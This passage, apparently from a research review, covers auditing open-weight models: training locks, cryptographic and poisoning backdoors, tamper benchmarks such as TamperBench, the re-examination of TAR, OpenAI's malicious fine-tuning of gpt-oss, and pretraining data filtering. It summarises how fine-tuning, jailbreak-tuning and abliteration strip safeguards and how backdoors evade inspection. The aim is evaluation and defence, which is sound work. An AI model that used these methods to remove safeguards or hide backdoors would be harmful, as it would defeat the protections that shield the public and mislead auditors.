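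One stated limitation of SpecDef is that it also blocks harmless training. In an earlier workshop paper, *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues therefore describe the method as a lock on training for any task and compare it with digital rights management. A developer who used it would give up one of the main reasons for releasing weights, which is to let other people adapt the model.

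The more serious limitation comes from a theorem about attackers who know how the defence works. If the defence has raised the largest singular value to M, an attacker who makes the model about k times larger can bring it down to the kth root of M. A value of 1,000,000 falls to 1,000 when k is 2 and to 100 when k is 3. The defender can keep raising α, but the k an attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of α.

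Rosati and colleagues tried this on a model with 360 million parameters. Undoing the defence took about four times as many parameters at α = 100,000 and about ten times as many at α = 10 million. At the higher value, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. These demands are easy to meet for a model this small. The same multiples would be a real obstacle for a hobbyist with a much larger model, though probably not for a government.

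The theorem applies to a broad class of defences that work by slowing training, and Rosati and colleagues conclude that these defences can't provide security against determined attackers. They still consider the defences useful for preventing accidents, such as a company unintentionally removing a model's refusals. An auditor could perhaps certify that narrower benefit, as long as they stated plainly in the certificate that it assumes no adversary.

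Even if fine-tuning were completely blocked, attackers would have other methods. Abliteration needs no fine-tuning, and the paper's threat model excludes attackers with the resources to train a model from scratch or to distil one (train a new model to imitate the original). *Undistillable Open Language Models with Teacher Scrambling* points out that an attacker can distil even an unmodifiable model into one that they can modify. A guarantee about the original weights doesn't cover the new model, which has its own weights.

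Another proposal is to store the weights in a form that only someone with a secret key can easily edit. Choi proves in *Secret Coordinates* that editing is harder without the key, but only for one kind of edit in a two-layer linear model, which is far simpler than any language model.

### Backdoors that full access does not reveal

A dishonest developer can also defeat an audit of the released model itself by planting a backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that makes a model misbehave on inputs prepared with a secret key and behave normally on all others.

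One construction in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses digital signatures to plant a backdoor in any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The paper proves that an examiner who can only send queries cannot feasibly find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ. Someone who reads the weights might still see the signature mechanism.

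Goldwasser and colleagues' stronger result applies even when examiners have the weights and the training data. The dishonest developer runs the normal training algorithm on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. Without the developer's secret key, nobody can tell the tampered numbers from random ones, or the finished model from one trained normally. The consequence they draw for certification is that a classifier can be practically indistinguishable from a perfectly robust one even though every input has a slightly altered version that fools it.

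This result depends on several assumptions:

- The examiner can do only a realistic amount of computation (formally, polynomial in the size of the model). With unlimited computing power, an examiner might find the backdoor.
- Certain mathematical problems are hard: lattice problems for one construction and the planted clique problem, which involves finding a hidden cluster in a random network, for the other. Most cryptographers believe this, but nobody has proved it.
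- The model is of a simple type, either a classifier built on random Fourier features or a network with one hidden layer of random weights.

The theorem shows that a clean inspection, even with full access to the weights, doesn't in general prove that a model has no backdoor. It doesn't show that a large language or image model can contain a backdoor that no auditor could find. The practical importance for misuse resistance is limited, because someone who wants harmful output from an open-weight model can usually remove its refusals. Backdoors matter more to a company that deploys a certified model and trusts it to behave normally.

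Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking the training instead of the finished model. The verifier could supply the random numbers, or the developer could prove that it sampled them fairly. This approach requires a standard training algorithm and much more computation, and it has to happen during training.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) has since shown that one common kind of backdoor can't be hidden in this way. In these attacks, the secret rule for recognising a trigger enters the model only through the labels on poisoned training examples. The attack works only if the training process can learn the rule from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same process. The attacker therefore can't install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion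 parameters were consistent with this.

The result doesn't cover backdoors planted through the training randomness, as in Goldwasser and colleagues' constructions, or written directly into the weights. It also assumes the defender already has labelled examples of the trigger, which an auditor inspecting a new release usually won't have. It concerns working out the trigger rule from those examples, which is a separate problem from detecting whether a model has a backdoor.

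## Testing safeguards by modifying the weights

An auditor can't sample the variants that people will make in the future, and the available proofs establish little about them. The auditor can, however, make harmful variants by attacking the released weights in the ways that someone with a stated budget might, then measure the most harmful model that results. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper et al., 2025) compares this to structural engineering, where a building has to bear loads several times heavier than any expected in use. The worst variant the auditor makes gives only a lower bound on how harmful a variant anyone could make, but this bound is usually much higher than the one obtained from prompts alone.

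Developers seldom publish such tests. Che and colleagues point out, for example, that Meta's published accounts of red-teaming Llama 2 and Llama 3 report no tampering attacks.

### How TamperBench works

The most systematic version of the test comes from Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*. They assume an attacker who has the full weights and wants a model that answers harmful requests and is still capable enough to be worth asking. For each model, they do the following:

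1. Measure the harmfulness and general ability of the model before any tampering.
2. Attack it in nine ways.
3. Repeat each attack 40 times with different training settings. A search program picks the settings, using the results of earlier trials to choose the next ones.
4. Set aside every attacked model that has lost more than 10% of its general ability.
5. Report the highest harmfulness among those that remain.

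The tests cover 21 models and total 7,560 attack runs. The models have 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters and belong to the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Five are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened against attack.

Two of the nine attacks imitate accidents by training the model on harmless data, one with full fine-tuning and the other with adapters. Six train it on harmful examples, using full fine-tuning, adapter training, training in other languages, and three forms of "jailbreak-tuning", which combines harmful examples with the tricks people use in prompts to get past refusals. The ninth disturbs the model's internal activations while it runs, without changing the weights.

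Harmfulness is a StrongREJECT score, for which a judge model rates each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1 based on whether it complies and how specific and convincing it is. An auditor whose criterion is a harmful-response rate would have to choose a cut-off or rewrite the criterion, because an average of 0.8 doesn't mean that the model answered 80% of the requests. Hossain and colleagues compared StrongREJECT with three other safety tests and found correlations of 0.54 to 0.71 between the tests' measurements of how much tampering increased harmfulness. The tests therefore show the same general trend, but two auditors using different ones could easily disagree about a particular model.

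General ability is measured by the score on 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The 10% limit is relative, so a model that scored 45% before the attack must score at least 40.5% afterwards.

### Why the test limits lost ability

Aggressive training can severely reduce a model's capabilities. When Hossain and colleagues removed the limit and searched only for harmfulness, full fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-8B's exam score from 59% to 18%. The judge can still rate such a model as harmful, because an answer can sound specific and convincing without being right. An auditor who reported the judge's rating would overstate the risk from a model that is nearly useless to a criminal.

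The budget claim covers only useful variants, and the limit defines "useful" numerically. Where to set the limit is a matter of judgement, and relaxing it from 10% to 20% produced higher harmfulness scores, with particularly large increases for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. The auditor should therefore fix this limit in advance, along with the limit on harmfulness.

Hossain and colleagues tested whether one exam, MMLU-Pro, can stand in for general ability. When the MMLU-Pro score fell by at least 10%, scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and coding also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases. This supports excluding models that fail the exam. It's weaker evidence that models that pass have kept their general ability, because they might have lost a skill the exam doesn't cover.

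The exam is also fairly short, at 560 questions. For a model that gets 45% right, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, while the limit allows a fall of 4.5 points. Using the same questions before and after cancels some of that noise, but a few models near the limit were probably misclassified.

### Every model had at least one bad variant

For each of the 21 models, at least one attack produced a StrongREJECT score above 0.74 while keeping the loss of ability within the limit. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached scores between 0.86 and 0.90.

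The most effective attack was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which gave the highest score for 14 of the 21 models and averaged 0.84. But plain full fine-tuning on harmful examples averaged 0.82, and training an adapter, which is much cheaper, averaged 0.81, so an attacker gains little from knowing the best technique.

These scores measure competence as well as willingness. In the Llama 3 family, the versions that Meta had trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests were slightly more harmful after tampering than the plain pretrained versions. Both refused about equally often by then, and the difference seems to come from the instruction-trained models' better answers. In the Qwen3 family, the instruction-trained versions were less harmful after tampering than the plain pretrained ones. Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 across the malicious attacks, compared with 0.84 for its plain pretrained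 version, partly because it refused more and partly because its harmful answers were worse.

The score before tampering matters as well. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before tampering and 0.90 after it. An auditor who published only the final score would hide that the model's safeguards were already rather weak.

Size doesn't seem to help. Hossain and colleagues ran a smaller search on two larger models, with 30 trials per attack and, for the adapter attack, only 64 harmful training examples:

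| Attack | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful adapter | Qwen3-8B: 0.81 | Qwen3-32B: 0.86 |
| Harmful adapter | Llama-3-8B-Instruct: 0.83 | Llama-3-70B-Instruct: 0.93 |
| Jailbreak-tuning | Qwen3-8B: 0.89 | Qwen3-32B: 0.88 |

They rightly call these experiments preliminary, since they tried only one or two attacks on each model. But one successful attack is enough to refute a claim of resistance, so more attacks could only have made the larger models look less resistant.

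TamperBench covers only language models, so an auditor of an image model would need different attacks and a different measure of lost ability.

### Defences that help against weak attacks

Researchers had hardened five of the 21 models. To compare defences on equal terms, Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences, applied each to the same three models using the settings from the original papers, and attacked the resulting models.

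Four of the seven defences (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) left average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended figure on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others, CTRL and T-Vaccine, reduced the Llama models' exam scores from between 0.38 and 0.46 to between 0.07 and 0.09, about what guessing would give on questions with up to ten options. Those models' average harmfulness after attack was still 0.70 or more.

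Researchers designed several of these defences to resist a weaker attacker, so Hossain and colleagues also tried a weakened attack. It trains an adapter for at most 64 steps on data that is only 2% harmful. They tuned two defences against it, then searched again for the attack settings that worked best on the defended models.

This time the defences helped somewhat. Booster, which trains a model so that a simulated step of harmful training has less effect, cut the score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the plain pretrained Llama-3-8B. A version of tamper-resistant training (TAR) cut the score from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. All of these defended models still reached at least 0.82 under the full-strength adapter attack.

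So Booster may be useful to a company that fine-tunes Qwen3-8B on customer data in which one example in fifty happens to be harmful, but it offers almost no protection against someone who sets out to train a harmful model. An auditor could honestly report the first result as "resists harmful fine-tuning", but a reader who saw only that phrase could not tell which situation the auditor had tested.

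### How one claim of resistance fell apart

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) describes TAR, a method meant to keep knowledge of weapons-related science out of a model even after an attacker fine-tunes it. TAR's developers tested it far more thoroughly than most, but outside researchers still overturned their result.

They began by scrambling the model's internal representations of hazardous material, so that it could no longer answer questions about it. Then they rehearsed the attack. In each of 750 rounds, their program simulated fine-tuning attacks of 64 steps, checked how well the attacked model was doing on the hazardous material, and adjusted the original weights so that the attack would achieve less next time. In symbols, TAR looks for weights θ that minimise

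λ₁ · average of L(attack(θ)) + λ₂ · R(θ)

Here L is low when the attacked model still contains no useful knowledge, R is low when the original model keeps its other abilities, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each goal counts.

The choice of L mattered a lot. An earlier method rewarded the defender for raising the attacker's error. Tamirisa and colleagues found that, with this training, the error rose sharply in the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker quickly recovered. They switched to rewarding uncertainty in the attacked model's predictions, which held the attacker back throughout the simulated attack.

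They tested the result on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy measure of hazardous knowledge. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The last column gives the score of the strongest rival method after the same attacks.

| Subject | No defence | TAR before attack | TAR after attacks (average) | Best rival after attacks (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% |
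| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% |

These figures cover up to 26 kinds of attack, which ran for 500 steps by default. They appear to show success, though accuracy on harmless subjects fell by 10.6 percentage points. TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After tampering, prompts designed to defeat the safeguards still succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

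Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, examined an earlier version of the work by Tamirisa and colleagues, who had claimed resistance to 28 attacks of up to 5,000 steps. They first reran three of the original biosecurity attacks five times each with the original code, changing only the random seed, which determines details such as the order of the training examples. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third recovered a score of about 45%. In the reruns, the best of the five attempts passed 60% for all three attacks. The published figures were within the range of the reruns, so the original experiment was not wrong, but the results vary with the seed and an attacker can try more than once.

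Small changes to its training settings made the attack succeed much more reliably. Qi and colleagues traced TAR's apparent strength to instability in the first few steps of fine-tuning, which damaged the model before it could relearn anything. Tamirisa and colleagues had tried to design TAR to avoid a similar flaw. Fine-tuning on biology text that TAR was supposed to leave alone also brought back most of the hazardous knowledge, which suggests that TAR had never removed it.

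The original paper also reported an average over all its attacks. Both teams found that adapter training largely defeated TAR, but only two of the 28 attacks used adapters, while 20 of the 28 were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same data with different settings. If 26 attacks left a score of 27% and two raised it to 65%, the average would be below 30%, even though either of those two attacks would recover nearly all of the lost capability. An auditor making a claim about the worst case therefore has to report the maximum.

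One version of TAR failed without any tampering. When Qi and colleagues asked the biosecurity questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers, its score rose from about 25% to more than 45%. A second version fixed this but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

In their revised paper, Tamirisa and colleagues cite this re-examination and claim resistance to "hundreds" of steps. They acknowledge that TAR's robustness to adapters and similar methods varies, and argue that developers can patch such weaknesses as they find them.

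Later tests showed that TAR reduces a model's ability more than its developers had reported. Hossain and colleagues measured an MMLU-Pro score of about 0.18 for the TAR model, compared with about 0.45 for the same model without it. About 8 percentage points of that gap come from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers. The benefit was a 0.12 drop in the worst harmfulness score. Che and colleagues found that TAR withstood eight of their nine fine-tuning attacks, but that the model often struggled to write fluently. Their result is compatible with that of Qi and colleagues, because their attacks lasted at most 16 steps and the ones Qi and colleagues reran lasted 1,000.

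### Why developers and outsiders get different numbers

TAR fits a general pattern. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, while tests by other researchers put the state of the art at several hundred. (They call these "second-party" tests, though not in ISO's sense of the term.)

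The gap can arise without dishonesty. Tamirisa and colleagues say that they added some attacks to their test set after those attacks had broken intermediate versions of TAR. This is a sensible way to build a defence, but it means the final version had already been repaired many times against attacks in its own test set. An outsider brings attacks that the developer never had a chance to repair against. Qi and colleagues found a similar problem with RepNoise, a defence that tries to turn the model's representations of harmful material into noise. Its developers had switched off random shuffling of the training data. With shuffling on, two of the three learning rates produced at least one run in five that was about as harmful as an attack on the undefended model.

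Some developers now report weaknesses in their own safeguards. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) presents a new method for removing hazardous knowledge and reports that neither it nor the older methods tested withstood fine-tuning. After 200 steps, the biosecurity score had recovered almost completely. The paper suggests reapplying the method after each round of fine-tuning, which works only while the developer controls the weights.

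This is a good reason for an auditor not to reuse the developer's tests. At the least, the auditor should run each attack with several seeds, report the worst result, and include attacks the developer hasn't seen.

### What happens when the attacker keeps training

A defence can pass an honestly conducted test and still fail a longer one. *A Few Steps Further* surveys 15 recent defences against harmful fine-tuning and sorts them by aim. Some are designed to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. Others let it learn but are designed to make its general ability collapse in the process, so that the attacker ends up with a useless model.

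All 15 defences rely on narrow assumptions about the attacker. A defence might protect the model against changes of a certain size, for example, or against short simulated attacks like those in TAR. Enough further training takes the model beyond what the defence was built to withstand.

The researchers tested six of the defences on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained an adapter with three passes through 9,000 harmful examples and checked the model at 21 points during training. They used three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs on defended models. In every run, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, and StrongREJECT scores rose by an average of 0.372.

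The 72 rises varied widely, from 0.022 to 0.520. The defences made practically no difference for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the highest learning rate, where the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one at 0.528. A Llama-2 model protected by a defence called Vaccine went from 0.013 to 0.393 while its general ability improved.

The main exception is the VAA defence, which kept the Zephyr model below 0.07 in every run. But before any attack, the protected Zephyr scored only 0.425 for general ability, compared with 0.664 for the ordinary version. A developer might reasonably reject a defence that removes over a third of a model's measured ability.

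In some other runs, the attack made the model harmful but also damaged it. Qwen3 with VAA, trained at the highest learning rate, ended with a harmfulness of 0.241, but its ability fell from 0.455 to 0.255, which is close to guessing. Zephyr with CTRAP, a defence meant to make harmful training destroy the model, rose in harmfulness from 0.028 to 0.521 and lost about 13% of its ability. Under a 10% limit on lost ability like the one in TamperBench, neither final model would count as a successful attack, although an attacker could have stopped earlier and kept a better model.

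Each run used a single seed, and all of them used the same data and the same basic attack. The researchers didn't tailor the attack to any defence, so a more determined attacker would probably do better. They also concede that even their longest attack was finite, so it is unclear whether VAA on Zephyr would fail after ten passes through the data.

They recommend plotting harmfulness and ability against the amount of training, with an undefended model as a reference. This follows an older rule for testing image classifiers, which is to check that doubling the length of an attack no longer increases its success. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, the auditor's result depends on when the tester chose to stop.

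Training steps make a poor scale for such a plot, because a step can contain any number of examples. The attacks in *A Few Steps Further* ran for 3,375 steps of eight examples, or 27,000 examples in total, counting repeats. Most of the attacks that Qi and colleagues ran on TAR had 1,000 steps of 64 examples, or 64,000 in total. The attacks in *A Few Steps Further* therefore used more than three times as many steps but less than half as many examples. A certificate of resistance to "1,000 steps" would be close to meaningless without the batch size.

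### Whether known attacks predict unknown ones

Kuo and colleagues and *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* both found that safeguards built to withstand fine-tuning can fail without any retraining. No auditor can try every attack, so it matters a good deal whether results from known attacks help predict how a safeguard will hold up against others.

Che and colleagues tested this most directly. They applied eight methods for removing hazardous biological knowledge to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved a copy at eight stages of each, which produced 64 models. They added a published TAR model and attacked all 65 in 11 ways. Five attacks changed only the prompt, and six tampered with the weights or activations.

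Three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in how much each of the 11 attacks raised each model's score. This could not have happened if every attack had exploited an unrelated weakness. It suggests that an auditor who has run a few varied attacks can partly predict the results of the rest.

Fine-tuning also gave a good upper estimate of how much knowledge prompt attacks could recover. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two types of fine-tuning attack recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of the five prompt attacks. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied a private prompt attack that most of the research team had not seen. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models.

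This result is useful to an auditor of a closed model, because if fine-tuning can't bring back the hazardous knowledge, a clever new prompt probably can't either. But on five models, about 8% of the total, the private attack elicited more from the model than fine-tuning did, so fine-tuning doesn't set a guaranteed upper limit on what even prompts can elicit.

The result is less helpful for open-weight models, where the auditor mostly worries about new kinds of tampering. The attacks that stood in for unknown ones were all prompt attacks, so the experiment doesn't show that known tampering attacks predict new ones. A slight sign that they don't is that harmful fine-tuning attacks differed considerably from one another, and the most important of the three patterns separated them from everything else.

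The sample is also smaller than it looks, because all the models descend from one original and 64 of them are snapshots from eight training methods. Che and colleagues note that the data points aren't independent and that other models may behave differently. They repeated the analysis on nine models with various kinds of refusal training, and three patterns explained 96% of the variation. But with only nine models, a few patterns will explain most of the variation in almost any data.

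Every removal method that left the model usable failed within 16 steps of fine-tuning on at most 128 examples, and attackers recovered more than 30 percentage points on the biosecurity questions. For six of the eight methods, a single step restored more than 25 points. Researchers have since reported exceptions, mostly from filtering the training data so that the model never learns the hazardous material.

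### The case for raising the attacker's costs

People who build these defences can fairly object that nobody expects them to be unbreakable. Enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so Casper and colleagues aim only to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently burdensome. Tamirisa and colleagues likewise aim to stop only attackers with limited computing power.

Qi and colleagues accept part of this, granting that TAR and RepNoise may make attacks harder in some cases and that a defence that only prevents accidents is still useful. They object to claims that go further than the tests, and their model for a good claim is the rating system for safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand 15 minutes of attack by an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools. The rating doesn't cover longer attacks or explosives, but buyers still find it useful.

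The comparison is useful for wording a certificate, but it makes the defences look stronger than they are. Fifteen minutes matters for a safe because someone may interrupt the burglar, but nobody interrupts a person fine-tuning a model at home. A burglar also has to open each safe separately, whereas once one person has removed a model's safeguards and uploaded the result, everyone else can download it. If removing the safeguards costs $5,000 and 1,000 people use the altered model, the average cost is $5 per person.

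Making a model harder to modify does more against an attacker who needs something that nobody has published, such as a model fine-tuned on data that few people have, because that attacker has to do all the work of modifying it. It also delays the first altered copy after release, which could be valuable if the developer or the authorities use the time to prepare.

Current defences may not add much to the training an attacker needs. In most of the defended runs in *A Few Steps Further*, harmfulness started to rise during the first pass through the data, over roughly the same stretch of training as in the undefended model. The paper gives no total for computing time, so the extra computation can't be calculated.

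## Testing whether the harmful capability is there at all

An auditor can also claim that the model lacks the knowledge or skill to be of more than little use to a criminal, even in a variant with no safeguards. For example, if a model knows very little virology, removing its refusals lets it answer virology questions, but its answers will still be poor.

A claim that a model lacks a harmful capability suits open-weight models better than a claim that it refuses harmful requests. Users can remove refusals with a small change to the weights, which leaves the underlying knowledge intact. If the knowledge is missing, an attacker has to add it, which takes data, expertise and computing power.

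A small change adapts the budget claim to capability. Let c(M) be variant M's score on a test of some dangerous ability, and let κ be the highest score the criterion allows. The auditor then asserts that c(M) ≤ κ for every variant M that someone can make within budget B. The auditor removes the model's refusals before testing because the model gets no credit for refusing.

The claim holds only for harms that require rare knowledge or skill. A language model that can write a business letter can also write a fraudulent one, and a developer could hardly remove that ability without ruining the model.

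### How OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested the model by training it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this method, called malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch.

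The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the behavior that earned high scores. The first stage rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general ability.

For biology, they then trained the model to browse the web while answering specialist question sets. They added exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, because in early experiments the model trailed human experts most at this.

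The main baseline was o3, a closed OpenAI model, in a version without refusals. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues also tested three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with the open-weight models |
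|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge (practical know-how) | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (errors in lab procedures) | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon (long answers about biological threats) | Worse | No clear difference |
| TroubleshootingBench (problems with unpublished procedures) | Worse | Better than all three |

The released model scored zero on the Gryphon test because it refused to answer. After malicious fine-tuning, it beat the approximate expert score of 20%, so testing only the released model would have badly understated its capability. The fine-tuned model still fell short of experts at debugging laboratory procedures.

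To test hacking ability, OpenAI trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles built around deliberately vulnerable programs, and kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test. The training may have slightly improved performance on those puzzles, but the change was within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. No model succeeded in any of the five simulated computer networks without hints.

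In most of its failures, the model misjudged time limits, mishandled its tools or gave up on promising approaches too early, problems that have little to do with security. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but an intruder trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

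OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that the model did not reach the High threshold in either area.

Outsiders had a limited part in the study. SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates biological risks, worked with OpenAI on four further tests. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. These results are slightly less reassuring than those from OpenAI's own tests, where the fine-tuned model trailed o3 on three of four. OpenAI also replaced its usual virology test with SecureBio's updated version. SecureBio, the evaluation organisation METR and the researcher Daniel Kang gave feedback on the study.

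But OpenAI did the adversarial fine-tuning itself and kept the resulting weights private. Outside testers could measure how capable OpenAI's fine-tuned model was, but not whether another team would have made a more capable one.

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Marginal risk is the harm that a release makes possible beyond what people can already do with existing models and other tools. OpenAI gave it more weight for gpt-oss than for earlier releases, because a developer can do little about an open-weight model once it is out. The company found that on most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little biological capability and that the marginal risk was small.

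OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model, gpt-oss, so it underestimated what attackers could get from the other models. This error makes gpt-oss look worse by comparison, which is the safer direction for a developer to err in.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a more serious weakness, which is that small increases can add up. If ten successive releases each raise the best open-weight score by 3 points, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution marginal, even though the score has risen by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend judging absolute risk as well.

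The comparison also goes out of date quickly. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones at hacking by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and by 4 to 7 months by mid-2026, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). Closed models also improved over that period, so an open-weight release that only keeps pace with them is far more capable than gpt-oss was.

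The institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, later tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 together. NIST reports that K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. GLM-5.2, which the agencies considered the most capable open-weight hacking model as of June 2026, averaged 11 steps, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The agencies judged that K3 could attack small, poorly defended networks on its own once someone directs it and gives it initial access.

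K3 was well behind the closed models but well ahead of the best model that people could previously download, so whether it added much risk depends on which it is compared with. The comparison with downloadable models seems more relevant to an auditor of open weights, because a closed model's developer can still monitor its users and cut them off.

Some developers now respond to a model's harmful capabilities before release. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model before release. Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights of GLM-5.3. Alibaba released its latest flagship model without weights.

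### Removing dangerous material before training

Attackers can usually recover knowledge that a developer suppresses after training, but a developer could instead keep the model from learning it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons.

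The filter had two stages. A program searched for documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, and let through about 92% of the training documents without further checks. A small classifier could then select which of the remaining documents to remove. In the strictest version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and removed everything the word list caught. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and the filtered models lost no measurable ability in unrelated subjects.

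A multiple-choice exam can be a poor test of whether a model lacks harmful knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP, where random guessing scores 25%. The model they trained on unfiltered data was trained only until it passed 50%, so the original exam could barely have distinguished knowledge from good guessing. They made a harder version by dropping questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model never sees the options side by side, and on that version the models trained on filtered data scored no better than chance.

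They then trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens (words or word fragments) of scientific text about the missing material. The training took about 10,000 steps and covered roughly 150,000 passages, more than twice the number of examples in most of the attacks that Qi and colleagues ran on TAR. The filtered models resisted this far better than models whose protections were added after training. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text did not restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a trained model's internal processing of hazardous material.

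This is much stronger evidence than exists for any refusal safeguard, but the attack was cheap. It used two GPUs for about 17 hours, which comes to $136 at an assumed $4 per GPU-hour, and the text it used amounted to about 0.06% of the model's original training data. O'Brien and colleagues agree that anyone who can run such an attack could run it for longer at little extra cost.

They expect data to be the main obstacle. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and genuinely dangerous material might be harder to assemble. That seems plausible for someone working alone, but the difficulty of collecting data offers less protection once somebody has shared the material or a model trained on it.

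A filtered model can also use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but combining the supplied text with fine-tuning defeated every defence the researchers tried.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right document could read it without the model's help. This is convincing when the document simply states the answer, but less so when a capable model can collect dozens of papers, reconcile them and explain them to a novice. Their models were small and not trained to hold a conversation, so their results can't show how much that kind of help would matter.

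The gpt-oss study shows why an auditor should ask exactly what a developer removed. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material and also roughly halved several biology datasets. Yet when Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a similarly capable model trained without that halving, they saw no substantial effect on biology scores. A statement that the developer "filtered the training data" could describe either study. To distinguish them, the auditor needs to see the data or at least the filter, and neither comes with the released weights.

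### Why filtering protects image models less

Child-safety organisations have similarly recommended removing pictures of children from image-model training datasets that include sexual content. A model trained on pictures of children and on adult sexual content may be able to combine them, even if its training data contained no abuse images.

*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model trained without pictures of children can still produce a picture of a child wearing glasses. The researchers used this harmless stand-in because generating abuse material would be illegal and unethical.

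Automated filters missed too many pictures of children. The best of more than 20 detection methods found 94% of those in a test set and wrongly flagged 35% of the other pictures. In a dataset with billions of images, missing 6% of the pictures of children would leave millions of them in the data. Creţu and colleagues applied this filter to two datasets and trained models on the remaining images. These still included an estimated 9,800 pictures of children in the smaller dataset and 519,000 in the larger.

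They measured resistance by the number of prompts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success. If each prompt succeeds with probability r, that number is the smallest n for which

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ ≥ 0.95

The filtered models needed 12 prompts in the case that was worse for the attacker and 9 in the other. Needing 12 prompts implies that r was still between 22% and 24%. But people judged the children in the filtered models' pictures to be, on average, more than seven years older than those in the unfiltered models' pictures.

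Fine-tuning removed most of the remaining protection. After 16 minutes of training on one GPU, the filtered model built on the smaller dataset needed one more prompt than its unfiltered counterpart, and the other filtered model needed no more than its own. The age difference shrank to about three years. Filtering made no significant difference when the researchers adapted models to depict a particular person.

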